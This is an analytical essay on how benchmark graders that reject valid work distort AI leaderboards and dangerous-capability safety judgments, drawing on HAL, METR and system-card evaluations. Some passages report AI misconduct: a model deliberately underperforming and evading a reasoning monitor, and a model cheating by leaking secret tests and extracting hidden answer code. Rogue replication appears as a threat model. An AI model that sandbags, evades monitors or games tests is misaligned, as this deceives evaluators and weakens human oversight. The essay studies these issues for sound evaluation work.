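HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, one made for the benchmark and a general-purpose one called the Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. But the τ-bench grader runs only if the agent ends the conversation by calling a particular tool or the simulated customer ends it with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit, and the simulated customer usually did not reply with the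 stop signal. The grader ran on only 51% of the Generalist's episodes, compared with 98% for the other scaffold, and HAL recorded the ungraded episodes as failures.

When Liu graded the missing episodes by the benchmark's own rule, the Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43% and the scaffolds tied. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because the correct response was to leave the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the score rose from 28% to 33%. In 23 of the episodes recorded as failures on these tasks, the agent had made the required change.

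This table shows how the missing grades affected the ranking of models within the Generalist scaffold. It includes a tenth model, Claude Opus 4, which HAL did not run with the other scaffold. The ranks use Liu's rounded scores.

| Model | Published score | Score with every episode graded | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52% | 60% | 1, 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41% | 50% | 2, tied 2 |
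| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 50% | 3, tied 2 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 43% | 4, 4 |
| o3 | 20% | 38% | Tied 5, tied 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 32% | Tied 5, 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 27% | Tied 5, 9 |
| o4-mini | 18% | 38% | 8, tied 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 37% | 9, 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 24% | 10, 10 |

The top four stayed on top, but the middle of the table changed considerably. Each score comes from only 40 to 82 episodes, so differences of a few points mean little. Across the 27 runs with the two scaffolds, grading every episode reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise comparisons (14%).

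Liu's other two findings on HAL did not involve rejected work. The cost column counted some model calls twice, exactly doubling the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs. In 68% of the public airline records, the list of the agent's actions also contained actions by the grader, which could mislead anyone using those records to check a grade.

Liu studied the effect of rescoring old τ²-bench runs with a new version of the grader. In the banking tasks, a correct and announced fix turned some failures into passes without turning any passes into failures. It reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise comparisons among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the airline tasks, new criteria changed 77 of 800 verdicts, in both directions, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

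In the telecom tasks, the re-grading itself produced false negatives. The re-grading program failed to recognize how four old files had been recorded, and it replayed their runs without the customer-side tools they depended on. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one from 99% to 17%. The program printed warnings about individual calls but no error, and still returned a score. Anyone who re-grades saved work should check that attempts known to be valid still pass.

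HAL's maintainers reproduced all three of Liu's findings about their leaderboard. They now mark the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound but have not changed the archived results. Liu suggests that leaderboards publish the share of episodes the grader scored. Readers who saw "30%, with 51% graded" would have known to treat the score with caution.

### When the order survives

With a true pass rate *p*, a false-negative rate *r* and a false-positive rate *q*, the formula for the observed pass rate can be written as

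observed pass rate = *q* + *p*(1 − *r* − *q*)

If *r* and *q* are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, agents with higher true pass rates still have higher expected scores, but the gaps between them shrink. Chance can reverse the observed order of agents that are close together.

The ranking can change when *r* differs between agents. Suppose one agent has a true pass rate of 80% and another has 75%, and the grader never passes invalid work. If it rejects 12% of the first agent's valid attempts and 5% of the second's, they score 70.4% and 71.3%, and the weaker agent ranks higher.

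The differences were much larger on HAL. The scores in the table imply that, by the benchmark's own rule, HAL recorded 13% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's valid episodes as failures, compared with 53% of o4-mini's and 58% of DeepSeek-R1's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 kept their ranks only because their scores were far enough from their neighbors' scores. GPT-4.1 had lost relatively little to the error, so it fell in the ranking when Liu corrected all the scores.

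False negative rates are likely to differ between agents whenever the error depends on something the agents do differently, such as how they end a conversation, format an answer, name a function or, in METR's threshold tasks, decide when to stop. Comparisons between scaffolds are especially vulnerable because a scaffold controls many of these behaviors for every model that runs in it. Liu concludes that leaderboards still work as rough guides because none of the errors changed which generation of models was stronger.

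An error that lowers every model's time-horizon estimate by the same percentage doesn't change the ranking or the doubling time, but it makes models appear to reach any fixed horizon later than they did. Correcting a 28% error like the one METR found would move that date earlier by 0.36 doublings, or about 47 days at a doubling time of 131 days. If stronger models lose proportionally more, as the composite agent did, the measured trend is also too slow.

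## Whether hidden capability changes safety judgments

Developers and outside evaluators use pass rates and time horizons to argue that a model cannot yet do something dangerous. If the graders have rejected valid work, the model is more capable than that argument assumes. Whether this changes the conclusion depends mostly on how far the score was below the level that would cause concern.

### From a low score to a judgment of inability

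In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and "rogue replication", in which a system acquires and keeps the resources to operate independently of humans. METR measured the model's time horizon, projected how far OpenAI's models could improve in six months, and compared the projection with the ability each danger would require. The projected ability was below both requirements, so METR judged the risk low.

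A simpler case shows when rejected work would overturn such a conclusion. Suppose an evaluator considers a model dangerous if it can complete a share *T* of the tasks in a suite, and the grader never passes invalid work. If the observed pass rate is *g* and the false-negative rate is *r*, the true pass rate is *g*/(1 − *r*). The model is over the threshold when

*r* ≥ 1 − *g*/*T*

The table uses a threshold of 50%.

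| Observed pass rate | True pass rate if *r* is 10% | *r* needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 51% | 8% |
| 40% | 44% | 20% |
| 30% | 33% | 40% |
| 15% | 17% | 70% |

A false-negative rate of 10% changes the verdict only for the model that scored 46%. At the 26% rate from the *FrontierPhysics* audit, the model that scored 40% would also be over the threshold, but the one that scored 30% would not.

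For the biology tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI counted every refusal as a success to get an upper limit on the model's ability. This raised the score on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold. On 108 questions about faulty lab protocols, it raised the score from 41% to 45%, still below the 54% threshold. Refusals aren't grading errors, but evaluators could similarly count all disputed grades as successes and check whether the conclusion changes.

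### Why errors on hard tasks matter most

The table uses the same grader error rate for every task. Grader faults tend to be more common on the hardest tasks, as Aggarwal and Hu found for the longest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Safety thresholds usually depend on long tasks, since strong models can already do most of the short ones. A suite's average false-negative rate can therefore be low even when its graders reject much of the valid work on the tasks that matter most to the safety judgment.

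Some safety arguments also depend on an agent being unreliable. METR doubted that models from the next six months would speed up AI research tenfold, partly because it expected them to fail more than 20% of the time on day-long tasks. People would therefore still have to check their work. But random rejections of valid work shorten the 80% time horizon much more than the 50% horizon, so they could make a dependable agent look like one that needs constant supervision.

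The problem is worse at higher levels of reliability. In a January 2026 note, a main contributor to METR's time-horizon study explains that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Even a few faulty tasks could hide that a model had reached that level.

In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI acknowledges that such errors can affect its own decisions. It uses capability measurements under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs. It warns that flawed evaluations risk "misrepresenting safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI doesn't identify any decision that a faulty benchmark has changed.

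### How much error a safety margin can absorb

Excluding seven faulty tasks from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lengthened the model's time horizon by 28%, but this did not change METR's risk assessment because METR had left a wide margin. Its worst-case projection for OpenAI's models was a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It used 20 hours as an upper limit to allow for other projection methods, and it considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger. Increasing the whole projection by 28% would give about 17 hours, still within the limit.

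METR also combined two corrections in the model's favor, excluding the seven tasks and counting runs with cheating as successes. The estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with a confidence interval of 2 to 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from concerning.

Margins like this can shrink quickly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's true time horizon could have been above 20 hours only if an error had hidden more than six-sevenths of it. Within months, METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from a different developer. That model's true time horizon would have been 20 hours if an error had hidden two-fifths of it.

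Another reason METR doesn't worry much about rejected work is that it treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on what agents can do in the real world. It had seen agents complete hour-long programming tasks but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Its early-2025 trial found little or no productivity gain for experienced open-source developers who used AI. The January note adds that AI developers can train models on any kind of task a program can grade, so scores on such tasks tend to overstate performance elsewhere.

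OpenAI, by contrast, describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model might do, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more ability. This is compatible with METR's view, which concerns how much of the tested ability carries over to messier work. Rejecting valid solutions widens the gap between a model's measured ability and its actual ability. That would undermine METR's conclusion only if the rejections hid more ability than agents lose when they move from benchmarks to real work, and nobody has measured that loss for dangerous tasks.

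Deliberate underperformance could hide about as much ability as grading errors do, and re-grading would not recover it. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A grader that rejected 19% of correct answers would lower the score by the same amount. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. Because the model was told to underperform, the experiment does not show that it does so on its own.

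### How many passing patches maintainers would merge

METR's merge study is the best evidence that some graders overstate useful ability by more than they understate it. In March 2026, METR reported that about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified would not be merged into the real projects.

METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects whose issues make up 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. For each one, they either decided to merge it or requested changes and gave their main reason.

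The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% mergeable patches would have an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they broke existing code or did not fix the issue.

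These results assume that SWE-bench Verified has no false negatives, since METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. METR gave two reasons for this assumption. People had screened the benchmark for unfair tests. The maintainers also reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and METR found that the grader had rejected valid work for only one issue (3.7%). Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results.

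OpenAI's audit weakens the argument from screening, because it found many unfair tests that the screening had missed. The check also covered only 27 issues, so by the Wilson formula the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. And the 3.7% doesn't estimate how often the tests reject working code, because the maintainers were judging whether they would merge a patch, and a correct fix with poor style could fail both the tests and the review.

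Even so, false negatives are very unlikely to close the gap. Suppose the tests pass 60 of 100 patches, and maintainers would merge 30 of those. For mergeable patches to total 60, maintainers would also have to accept 30 of the 40 that failed the tests, or 75%. At the top of the range, 18%, they would accept about seven.

METR does not conclude that the agents cannot write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the style problems.

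### Why opposite errors do not simply cancel

A task suite can have the right average score and still lead evaluators to the wrong conclusion about dangerous capability. For example, lenient tests might pass some invalid attempts at short tasks, while strict tests reject most valid attempts at long ones.

| Task length | Tasks | Valid attempts | Attempts the grader passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 60 | 68 |
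| Long | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The overall pass rate is correct at 70%, but the agent can do half of the long tasks and the grader passes it on only a tenth. An evaluator who judges autonomy by the long tasks will badly underestimate the agent. OpenAI found both kinds of fault in SWE-bench Pro, but the number of tasks with each does not show whether the faults cancel out at any particular task length.

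The reason for a rejection also affects which abilities it is evidence against. If a maintainer rejects a working patch because the code is verbose, that is evidence against the agent's ability to replace a developer, but much weaker evidence against its ability to keep a stolen copy of itself running, since untidy code would often be good enough for that. A patch that does not fix the issue is evidence against both abilities.

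The same question arises with ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in the Astra system card in which the agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent passes only if it runs its own code on the target and a judge confirms that it used the intended flaw, so an agent that breaks in through an unrelated flaw fails. That verdict is correct if the test is meant to measure whether the agent can exploit the given flaw, but it is a false negative if an evaluator uses the score to judge whether the agent can break into systems.

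### The scoring dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the treatment of disputed runs mattered most. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

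| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Seven months earlier, counting cheating as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by only about 40%.

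None of the three rules for grading cheating attempts measures what the model could have done honestly. Failing these attempts is correct because they are invalid, but a failure doesn't show that the model was unable to do the task, since it may never have seriously tried. Leaving the attempts out avoids this problem but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do.

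Some disputes about cheating may also be about what the instructions allow. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task disallows, and it notes that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. If the wording does not clearly rule out a shortcut, marking a solution that uses it as cheating could be a false negative. The two examples METR describes do not have this ambiguity.

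METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable provisional judgment, but the time horizon did little to support it. The other benchmarks may have grading faults too, and a trend is least useful for judging a model that departs from it.

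### What the 2026 system cards rely on

Anthropic's recent judgments about AI research depend less on graded tasks than METR's do. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

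Five of the 16 employees surveyed did not initially choose the lowest answer, "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. After Anthropic followed up with those five, 15 of the 16 had given that answer, and the other never answered the question directly. METR objected that "unlikely" could mean almost anything from 0% to 50%. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated research. METR's evaluations included graded tasks, so such tasks still supported the conclusion.

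Later system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, take a similar approach. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was on the expected trend and well below the company's engineers in AI research, and said METR's testing was consistent with this. In July, it concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Grading errors have little direct effect on a comparison with staff, but they can make a saturated test look as though models still have room to improve, so a developer may rely on the test for too long.

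OpenAI relies more heavily on graded tasks. Its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 introduced five tests of a model's ability to improve AI systems. They cover debugging research experiments, writing fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, training a small language model, improving an existing model, and a revised version of MLE-bench. OpenAI used the same five tests in September to support its judgment that GPT-6 Astra was below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The July card includes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the self-improvement section of the September card contains no outside evaluation.

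OpenAI does disclose some faults. It stopped using the research test OPQA after finding that some of the test's problems were unsolvable under the test conditions. It also found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can find security flaws, could not accurately trace a flaw to its source. OpenAI had used that grader for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but the fault probably did not affect that month's risk classification, because OpenAI had reported the test for information only, without a threshold. For Astra, it added an agent to check the cause of each flaw and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

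These disclosures don't show how often the current graders reject valid work, and OpenAI gives no false-negative rates for its five self-improvement tests. Even a few errors could change the safety judgment. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41 bugs) on the debugging test, a score OpenAI places below its indicative threshold for "High" capability. If that threshold were 85%, for example, three wrongly rejected solutions would be enough to hide that the model had crossed it.
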